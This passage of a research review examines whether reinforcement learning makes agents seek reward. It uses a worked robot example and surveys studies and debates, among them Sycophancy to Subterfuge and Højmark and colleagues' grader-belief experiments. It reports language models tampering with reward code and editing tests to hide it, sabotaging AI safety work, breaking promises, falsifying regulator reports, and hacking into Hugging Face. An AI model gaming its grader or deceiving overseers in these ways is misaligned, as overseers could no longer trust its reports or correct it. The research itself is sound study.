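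*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rewards that models derive from their own outputs. One such method has a model answer a question several times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. As training continued, the majority reward kept rising while the share of rewards that matched the truth fell. The researchers tuned four training settings across five methods to rule out a badly chosen setting as the cause. Some methods failed by drifting towards very short answers, and others through repetition.

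In both studies, the most highly rewarded behaviour was useless, but the models became good at mathematics before they learned it. Correct answers were presumably an easy way to raise the reward until the models found something that raised it further. Someone who knew only the best policy would have predicted the collapse but not the improvement before it.

### Having a best policy and finding it

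Whether pressing is best depends on the rewards and on how the workshop works. Whether a particular robot ends up pressing also depends on what it believes, how far ahead it plans and what it happens to try. Even AIXI may never converge on optimal behaviour if its starting weights are badly chosen, although adding a good method of exploration can help (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). This is compatible with AIXI's optimality, which concerns an average over environments for a given choice of starting weights.

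*AIXIjs* includes an extreme example, an agent designed to start with a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps. In a trap it would lose 5 units of reward per step for ever, while waiting in the corner would lose it only 1 unit per step. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never found out.

Limited foresight can have a similar effect on an agent that knows its surroundings perfectly. Another *AIXIjs* environment gives 4 units of reward on each step for one action, or 1,000 units after six steps of choosing the other. The second option averages about 167 units per step, roughly forty times as much. An agent with a complete and correct model chose it when planning at least six steps ahead, but took the 4 units when planning fewer.

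The workshop robot could go wrong in both of these ways. If it expects the button to give it a shock, it may never press it, even where pressing is best. If it plans only five steps ahead, it will keep pressing for one unit of reward at a time, even though the bench beside it is full of radios worth 30 each.

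## Can a learner get stuck at the button when a better policy exists?

A learner can get stuck at the button even when another policy would earn it more, because it learns only from what it does. A robot that mostly presses the button gets a lot of experience with pressing and very little with repair. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to a coupling between learning and data, in which an agent's current behaviour determines what it can learn from next. This coupling can hold an agent on a series of plateaus, so that it learns one thing at a time even when learning several at once would be better.

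In the workshop, the robot gets reward for its early button presses, so training makes it more likely to press again. It then attempts repairs less often, and most attempts fail because it is still clumsy. It never gets the practice that would make repairs worthwhile. Its low estimate of a repair attempt's value stays accurate, but only because the robot never improves.

### The trap in numbers

Suppose the robot can either press the button or attempt a repair, and each takes one step. A press gives 1 unit of reward. A finished repair gives 5, but the untrained robot finishes only one attempt in 100, so an attempt gives 0.05 units on average. If practice raised the success rate above one in five, attempting repairs would give more reward on average than pressing.

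Let q be the probability that the robot attempts a repair. Its average reward per step is

J = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.05 = 1 − 0.95q.

The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, the log-odds of pressing, which is ln((1 − q)/q). It starts at 0, which means an even chance of either action. At each step, training moves θ in the direction that raises J, by an amount proportional to the slope of J. That slope is 0.95q(1 − q), so with a step size of 0.1 each step adds

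0.095 × q(1 − q)

to θ. The first step adds about 0.024. Later steps add less, because a robot that rarely attempts repairs gains little by attempting them even more rarely. Once q is small, it is close to e^(−θ), and after t steps

q ≈ 1/(0.095t).

The chance of an attempt falls from about 1 percent at step 1,000 to about 1 in 95,000 at step 1,000,000. It never reaches zero, but the chances between those two steps add up to ln(1,000)/0.095, or only about 73 attempts. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, the learner finishes an average of 0.73 repairs in almost a million steps. Training ten times longer would add about 24 attempts.

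A robot that chose at random one step in ten would do much better. If half of its random choices were repairs, it would make about 50,000 attempts in a million steps and finish about 500. But this works only if a single choice is enough to start a whole attempt. If a repair takes twenty separate choices in a row, and the robot makes each with probability one in twenty, it will complete the sequence about once in 10²⁶ tries.

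The longer the robot has spent pressing the button, the longer the habit also takes to reverse. Suppose somebody teaches the robot to repair radios perfectly, so that an attempt is now worth 5 units. The same training rule then moves the log-odds back by 0.4 × q(1 − q) per step. The robot returns to even odds after about 240 steps if the lesson comes at step 1,000, and after about 240,000 steps if it comes at step 1,000,000.

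The calculation uses exact gradients, which take both actions into account even when the robot hardly ever chooses one of them. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner with exact gradients eventually finds the best of a fixed set of options. Its shortfall after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t, a rate that the paper proves can't be improved. However, the learner's speed depends heavily on where it starts. In the paper's example, three options give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that began with a 5 percent chance of choosing the best option and a 1 percent chance of choosing the second-best converged quickly. With those two chances swapped, it stayed near the second-best option for a long time. The theorem doesn't help the untrained robot, because pressing is the better of its two options until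 it has learned to repair.

Most learners lack exact gradients and see only the rewards of the actions they take, so committing early is riskier. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's *committal rate*, which measures how fast the probability of an action approaches 1 if the learner keeps choosing it. A learner can be sure of reaching the best policy only if it commits slowly to inferior actions. If the robot's chance of attempting a repair fell as 1/t², for example, it would average only about 0.001 attempts after step 1,000, however long it ran. Learning can also be slow in tasks with many stages, even with exact gradients. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the learner's preference for the best action falls at first, while it is still learning what to do in other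 situations.

### Agents that failed without settling on the button

Metoyer's key-and-door experiment is a more direct test, because abandoning the task was demonstrably not the best policy. The satisfaction signal imitated hunger. Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started an episode at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. The agent's total drive, D, was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75. When D fell, the agent gained reward equal to the fall, and when D rose, it lost reward equal to the rise. The extra action, which serves as the button, reset all three needs to zero.

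The signal's limit of 0.75 per episode follows from how these rewards add up. Over T steps they come to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

because everything in between cancels. D is never negative, so the total is at most D₀ however often the agent presses, and discounting doesn't raise this limit. Solving the game brought a separate reward of up to 1, with a small deduction for time. With that reward included, the best routes that Metoyer found had a discounted return of at least 1.46.

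Metoyer trained the agents for 2 million steps per run with PPO, a widely used method that changes the policy a little at a time. Across four settings, only 2 of the 80 runs with the reset action solved the first game. In a second game, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, the reset action cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to none. The satisfaction signal was useful without the reset action. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the first game with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the satisfaction signal added, and 1 of 20 once the agent could also reset its needs.

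The failed agents behaved almost randomly, as their *entropy* shows. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero when one action is certain, and with seven actions it is highest, at 1.95, when all are equally likely. The median entropy of the policies with the reset action was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings of the first game. Agents pressed the button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14 percent by pure chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent.

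This was a failure to learn. The worked example doesn't explain it, because these agents never stopped trying other actions. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal and its better reward at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the route before losing it.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would press the button about 91 times in a full 640-step episode. That would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it had learned anything. The frequent small rewards for pressing might then prevent the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

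Charging for each press solved the problem:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the game | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still pressed at least once per episode, but they also solved the game. In a simplified version of the game, the best policy stops pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, so a penalty well above that level was enough here. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 and used one learning method in two small games, so the 0.1 figure may not apply to other systems.

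The result at a cost of 0.1 was a surprise, because Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of the 20 runs would solve the game. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and, in the last three, also recorded a digital fingerprint of the prediction file, though nobody outside the project timestamped it. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including a formula for how tempting an exploit would be and a prediction that refilling needs would speed up learning.

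In some runs without the reset action, agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two grew. Metoyer suspected a version of the trap, in which this habit took hold before the agents first found the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have left at most 4 of 20 with the habit. But 10 of 20 had it, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start, so early experience of the better reward was not enough to prevent the habit.

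### Drugs in Snake and loops in a boat race

In earlier work, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir looked for something closer to addiction (*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2018). They used the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake grow several times as much, so it ran out of room sooner.

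They drew on a 2004 model by Redish, in which cocaine produces a surge in the brain's prediction error that learning can't cancel. Prediction error is the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. Under Redish's model, the robot's estimate for pressing would rise forever instead of settling at 1. The Snake agents, however, used an ordinary learning rule.

Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees a preference for the drug:

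(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀,

where n is the width of the board and L₀ the snake's starting length. It says that the drug's extra reward now must outweigh anything the snake could still earn later, so it describes a case where the drug is the better choice at that discount factor, not a failure to find something better. On their 8-by-8 board, with a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9, k would have to exceed 55. The experiment that they describe as meeting the condition used k = 6, so it did not test the formula.

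Agents in the games where the drug gave a reward levelled off at lower scores than agents in a game where it gave none. The agents in the rewarding-drug games ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues concluded that these agents may have settled on a balanced but inferior policy, and that better exploration could fix this. If so, the agents did get stuck, but the result is only weak evidence of addiction.

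Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found learners that did get stuck repeating an action. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play small grid games through text. Their main training method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Besides the reward, they kept a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted.

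In *Boat Race*, the agent earns reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. Models of all four sizes learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. The two largest earned a reward of about 22, but their hidden scores were near zero.

The loop resembles the button trap and was a poor result for the designers, but the models may have missed very little reward by staying in it. Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the best policy and put the attainable reward at about 50. Yet a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game earned a reward of only 24, with a hidden score of 48.

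*Island Navigation* is a clearer case because the reward matches the designers' aim. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, and GRPO reinforced heading for it because drowning early loses less reward than wandering. Walking to the real goal would have scored about 45. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model did this, but other runs of the same model did not do so reliably.

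Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts didn't help, because none of the attempts included the better route. In another game, where a forbidden shortcut earned more reward than the safe path, prompting the models to consider unexplored regions only delayed their use of the shortcut. A longer record of past moves made no difference. A small bonus for higher entropy changed almost nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the models write incoherent text.

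The entropy bonus varies a model's choice of individual words, but finding a new route requires following a different plan for many steps. The twenty-step repair is hard to find for the same reason. Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, since models that can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward find the exploit first. Metoyer's agents failed in nearly the opposite way, by never becoming confident about anything.

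### When language models stop exploring

Developers who train language models on mathematics and code use entropy to watch for premature confidence. They usually measure it for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes next, as

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each possible token and the sum runs over all of them. Applied to the robot's two actions in the worked example, entropy is 0.69 at the start, about 0.06 at step 1,000 and about 0.0001 at step 1,000,000.

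*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same feedback loop as the worked example. Training reinforces whatever succeeds, which concentrates the policy, lowers its entropy and reduces exploration. In one of the guide's runs, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured what models gained as their entropy fell. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without any measure to keep entropy up. On average, 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The relation between test performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

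R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy runs out, H is 0 and performance stops at b − a. A model whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 has gained 0.54a and has only about 0.11a left to gain. Using the first 36 steps of a run, Cui and colleagues predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

Cui and colleagues also worked out why entropy falls. Reinforcing an action that is already likely concentrates the policy, while reinforcing a rare one spreads it out, and most of the reinforcement during training went to likely actions. They therefore limited the updates that concentrated the policy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the better of their two methods raised average scores from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for one with 32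 billion.

Those gains suggest that some models had stopped improving too soon. But they had become better at mathematics before they stopped, so their problem is much milder than endlessly pressing the button. Cui and colleagues also cautioned that their curve may not be universal, and later experiments support that caution.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held a model's entropy near its starting level throughout training. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed, so a model can improve without giving up exploration. The link between entropy and performance also varied by test. Average accuracy on a coding test rose as entropy fell (correlation −0.89), while on a competition test it tended to rise with entropy (correlation 0.42).

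Low entropy alone can't distinguish a robot stuck at the button from one that has learned its task well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on models of two sizes and found that accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with entropy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Entropy was also higher in failed answers than in correct ones, so some of the lost variety was variety in mistakes.

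One of the runs collapsed and never recovered. The model's accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself. If every attempt in a group fails, none scores above the average, and training has nothing to reinforce. A group made up entirely of button presses also gives training nothing to reinforce. At step 1,000,000 of the worked example, only about one in 12,000 groups of eight attempts would include a repair attempt.

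A learner can also get stuck from the start, even without a button. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one arm. With ten arms of ten points each, the model never found a correct path, so it received no reward and learned nothing. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed, including one that credits useful intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers. Penalizing button presses was enough for Metoyer's agents, which had already found the goal by chance, but it can't help a learner that never does.

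The model did learn to solve the hard networks, under the same training method, when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier ones with five arms of five points. Networks that were too simple did not work. With two arms, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and with arms of two points, it learned to look the answer up directly. The workshop owner would therefore do better to start the robot on faults it can sometimes find by searching the circuit than on radios that only need a new battery.

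## Does training make an agent want the reward, or only repeat what was rewarded?

Training can produce an agent that wants reward or one that only repeats what was rewarded, depending on how the agent learns, how varied its tasks are and what it has had a chance to try. The robot in the worked example of the trap could only repeat, because its whole policy was one number and couldn't represent the idea of reward. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its training text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning. It could in principle predict which actions will earn reward and choose them for that reason. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions because they are expected to bring reward, whatever the task is.

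While the button works, both kinds of agent press it. Their behavior differs if the owner moves the wire to a second button and tells the robot. A robot that only repeats what was rewarded will keep pressing the old button until training weakens the habit, much as Olds's rat kept pressing briefly after the current was switched off. A reward-seeking robot will walk over to the new button, although it has never been rewarded for pressing it.

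Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking, and examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) show that either can occur without the other. The boat that circled in the lagoon was hacking its reward but not seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward. A language model that could cheat on a programming test, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward even though it behaves as its designers intended, and they would not like its reason.

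### What reward does to a learner

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people had wrongly assumed trained agents would pursue reward. In his account, a reward arrives after the agent has acted and strengthens whatever computations led to the action, so what the agent comes to value depends on what it was doing and thinking when its rewards arrived. If the agent has never pressed the button, no reward has strengthened any thought of pressing it, and the agent need not come to want to press it.

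A reader's comment under *Reward button alignment* retells Turner's example. A trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's rubbish-collecting thoughts, and it comes to value tidying up. When it later gets the chance to press the button itself, it can foresee that pressing would change its values, so it leaves the button alone in order to keep tidying.

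Hardly anyone disputed the first step of Turner's argument. Some researchers replied that they had already said the same thing, and Richard Ngo, who had made a similar point before, thought Turner had put it far too strongly. The later steps are more open to dispute. For instance, they assume the robot won't try the button before its other values have formed, but a robot that explores at random usually will, as Metoyer's agents did. Turner's argument applies to a robot whose button is hidden or hard to reach, or one that already understands enough to stay away, but it gives little reason to think that a robot that has just started learning will avoid a button within easy reach.

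### Would training favour an agent that predicts reward?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that the policies produced by reinforcement learning are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but he expected training to push capable systems towards seeking reward. If a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Training favours policies that get more reward, so over time it should favour the reward-seeking policy.

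The advantage comes entirely from cases where the reward doesn't match the task. Suppose the workshop robot gets 30 units for each radio that passes the owner's inspection, and a proper repair takes 20 steps. On 5 radios in every 100, a five-step trick produces enough sound to pass. A robot that tries to mend every radio needs 2,000 steps to get through 100 radios and earn 3,000 units. A robot that predicts what will pass inspection uses the trick where it works and needs only 1,925 steps, so it earns about 4 percent more per step. With a perfect inspector, the two robots would earn the same and training would favor neither. Christiano called a perfect match between reward and task an extremely strong condition, and thought Turner should have stated it if the argument relied on it.

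Predicting the inspection may take extra work, however. If the robot spends one extra step per radio thinking about the inspector, it needs 2,025 steps and does slightly worse than the honest repairer. Christiano's argument therefore works best for systems that can predict their graders with little effort and whose graders often make mistakes.

Turner also objected that training doesn't just find the policy with the highest reward. It modifies what the agent already does, which can leave the agent far from the best policy, as happened with the robot that almost never attempted a repair. Turner also gave the example of people, who learn partly from reward signals in the brain but care about much else. Christiano found the comparison weak because so much else in the brain shapes what people want.

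In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two. If early rewards nearly always coincide with finished tasks, the agent might come to want finished tasks, reward, or both, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly wants finished tasks may later understand its situation well enough to avoid experimenting with reward, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug. It would then deliberately leave its exploration incomplete, and might never discover the policy that Christiano expects training to favour.

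John Wentworth gave a different reason to expect a general aim, which is that training favours compact ones. "Get the reward" is a single rule that covers radios, clocks and toasters, while a separate habit for each appliance takes more room to store. But "make the appliance work" is about as short and would earn nearly as much reward, so compactness alone doesn't explain why an agent would want reward in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) similarly describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training could favour equally. For instance, a robot might want to be the version of the program that the owner keeps, and would then seek reward only while doing so helped it to be kept.

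Ngo doubted that reward was a natural goal for an agent to form. The word "reward" can refer to several things, a point that came up in a discussion of *Physics of RL*, an essay that models the question mathematically. A model might think about what its grader wants, what will change its own parameters, or which number is stored at a particular place in memory. For the workshop robot, the candidates include the owner's approval, the movement of the button, the pulse in the wire and the number that the software reads. These all occur together during ordinary training. An agent could adopt any one of them as its goal, and these goals lead to different behaviour once somebody cuts the wire.

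### How a button becomes something an agent wants

Byrnes's essay gives instructions for making an agent want a button press. It assumes an agent that plans, which has two learned parts besides its world model's raw predictions of what comes next: a way of generating possible plans, and a *value function*, which estimates how good each imagined situation would be. The agent acts on the plans that this function rates highly. To make such an agent want the press, its trainers would:

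1. Let it learn about the world first, for example from videos in a closed training environment.
2. Turn off its other sources of reward, such as a bonus for satisfying curiosity, and reset its value function to zero. Making the other rewards much smaller than the button's might also do.
3. Give it a camera view of the button and press the button a few times. Each press comes just before a reward, so credit assignment raises the estimated value of seeing the button pressed.
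4. Promise presses in exchange for work, and keep the promises, so that the agent learns to trust them.

An agent has to press the button to start wanting it, because the presses change the value function, which then guides all later planning. Telling the agent about the button isn't enough. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug, which hooks people who try it but not people who have only heard of it.

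The simple update rule from the start of the report shows why the other drives matter. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1, three presses raise the estimated value of a press to 0.27. If everything else has a value of zero, the press is then the most valuable thing the agent knows. If satisfying its curiosity has a steady value of 0.5, the press overtakes it only after seven presses, when the estimate reaches 0.52. If curiosity is worth more than 1, the press never overtakes it.

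One objection is that reinforcement learners usually need an enormous number of rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed millions to play Go very well. Byrnes replies that this is a limitation of AlphaZero and that an agent with a good world model can do much more with a few rewards. A person who has enjoyed one meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, book a table and find out which bus to take when the road is closed, all without practicing the trip. Similarly, the agent would need only a few presses to learn what it wants, because it would already know a great deal about how to get things.

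The agent in this account wants the press and may not care about reward as such. Byrnes compares it to a hungry person who wants to eat, and whose brain happens to produce a reward when they do. So the same reward can create a different want if the agent can't see the press. Suppose the agent writes an email, and the trainers pause it, score the email and restart it with the reward already delivered. The agent never sees a button or a pleased face, so credit assignment attaches the value to sending a good email. Another reader wondered whether the agent would prefer the button if it later found one, just as a pupil punished for cheating might cheat once the teacher leaves the room.

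Byrnes sees no conflict with Turner here. Turner denied that every trained agent must want its button pressed, while Byrnes claims that trainers can make one that does if they choose to. Turner was also probably thinking of methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, whereas Byrnes was thinking of agents that plan with a world model, as he thinks the brain does.

### What else might the agent come to want?

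Readers of the essay questioned whether the agent would still want to press the button as it became more intelligent. People with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, and an agent might treat its attraction to the button as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes answers that people want to quit because the drug competes with their other drives, and that his recipe turns those other drives off in the agent. Portenoy's patient, who begged for limits on her stimulator, fits this answer. But the answer makes the result less general, since an agent trained on many kinds of reward would have other drives.

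Another worry is that the agent would come to want something closely associated with the press, such as the internal state that follows it, or red buttons in general. Byrnes replies that his agent never stops learning. If it gets somebody to press a different red button and no reward comes, it lowers its estimate of that button's value, and after a few such failures it wants only the real one pressed. This is a good answer for mistakes the agent can correct, but it fails for actions that can't be undone. Byrnes also concedes that an agent's wants are hard to predict when it can modify itself or deliberately avoid certain experiences.

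A third reader asked about the steps that lead to a press. The value function might learn to assign high value to a person walking towards the button, or to gaining useful knowledge, because these often come before reward. A more reflective agent might keep valuing them for their own sake. The usual learning rule does spread value back to earlier events, so this could happen in Byrnes's agent too. Whether such values would last depends on whether the agent keeps checking them against the presses they once predicted.

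### From easy gaming to altering the reward

Experiments on language models have since tested parts of this dispute. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could flatter a user's political views, and in a later one it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then put the model in a situation it had not trained on, with access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A version of the model not trained on the earlier tasks never altered its reward in 100,000 trials.

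The model edited its reward code without having been rewarded for that before, so it did more than repeat a rewarded action. But it made such edits in only about one trial in 730, after a curriculum that the researchers had designed to lead toward them. The result also fits a broad habit of editing whatever file records the score, which an agent could learn from the checklist task without wanting reward.

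Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, used more realistic tasks. The researchers gave a model general information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in settings unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

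*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that models can come to treat a grader's approval as a target separate from the task. But sabotage earned the model nothing, so wanting reward doesn't obviously explain it. The cited study's best-known remedy, *inoculation prompting*, also gives some support to Turner's view. Trainers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model can still earn reward by cheating, but less of the bad behaviour spreads to other settings. If an instruction can change what a model learns from a rewarded act, the reward alone doesn't determine what the model comes to value. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and note that it can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

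*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested whether models find loopholes without being told to look for them. Each of its four games had a different weakness, including one that allowed reward tampering and one that relied on self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit these weaknesses. This supports the view that reward hacking arises easily, but a model can find a loophole by trial and error, as the boat did, without knowing that there is a grader.

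### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, came closer to testing what happens when the wire is moved to a second button. They changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work in training, and measured whether its behaviour changed as a result. The more its behaviour changed, the more reward-seeking they considered it.

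Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise a test. One model in the study chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore taught the model what various parties liked by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate.

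At first they taught each model the wishes of one party at a time, and the results were useless. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. To prevent such inferences, they made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style and users the other, and the second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use the first style, the measure is

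Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)),

the difference in log-odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The choice of style, such as single or double quotation marks, did not affect how well the code worked. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Small positive values of Δ are therefore hard to interpret, and changes in Δ over training are more informative.

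They applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions of the model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions of belief. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or European law. When neither party was the grader, the gap between the two changed little.

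That comparison counts against the objection that later checkpoints are simply better at absorbing documents, because then the gaps between users and leadership should have grown as well. The trend was clear on the short programming tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its work without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

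| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint also changed its behaviour far more than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. In one promise-task run, which the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It also wrote that the grader would run the tests regardless, and it broke the promise.

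The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed almost nothing, so the whole effect came from the copies that learned the grader rewarded honesty. A strong habit of finishing tasks could explain the 87 percent, but it doesn't easily explain the fall to 9 percent, because those copies had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both kinds of document lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started.

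This is the best behavioural evidence so far for Christiano's side. We wouldn't expect a model that only repeated rewarded actions to change its quotation marks after reading about a grader's preferences. Turner's side can reply that the effect was small early in the run and grew later, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. The method also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification.

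Other researchers had trained two models to cheat on tests, which apparently made one much more attentive to its grader and the other only a little more so. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15.

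Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found representations of graders inside Claude Fable 5, including when the model wrote nothing about graders. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model was using its representations of graders to earn reward, the advantage Christiano predicted.

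Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, now regards reward-seeking as the usual outcome in current models. He cites an incident in which models hacted into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, so the models must have derived it from pursuing high reward. But a general habit of getting past obstacles would also lead to actions that training never rewarded, so the incident is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it.

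The effect may also be less widespread than he suggests. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will turn a language model into a reward-seeker.

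### Why variety might matter

The difference between models may come from how varied their training was. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

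Variety in training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose the workshop robot has 10,000 practice attempts, divided equally among different kinds of appliance. A habit that suits one appliance improves only with practice on that appliance, and after n attempts it succeeds with probability n/(n + 100). Working out what the owner will reward is harder to learn, but it improves with every attempt on any appliance, so after all 10,000 it succeeds with probability 10,000/(10,000 + 5,000), or 67 percent. If there are more than 50 kinds of appliance, each habit gets fewer than 200 attempts and succeeds less often than that.

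| Kinds of appliance | Attempts at each | Success of a separate habit | Success of predicting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99% | 67% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 91% | 67% |
| 50 | 200 | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 67% |

Training should favour the habits if there are fewer than 50 kinds of appliance, and predicting the reward if there are more, even though the robot gets no more practice in total.

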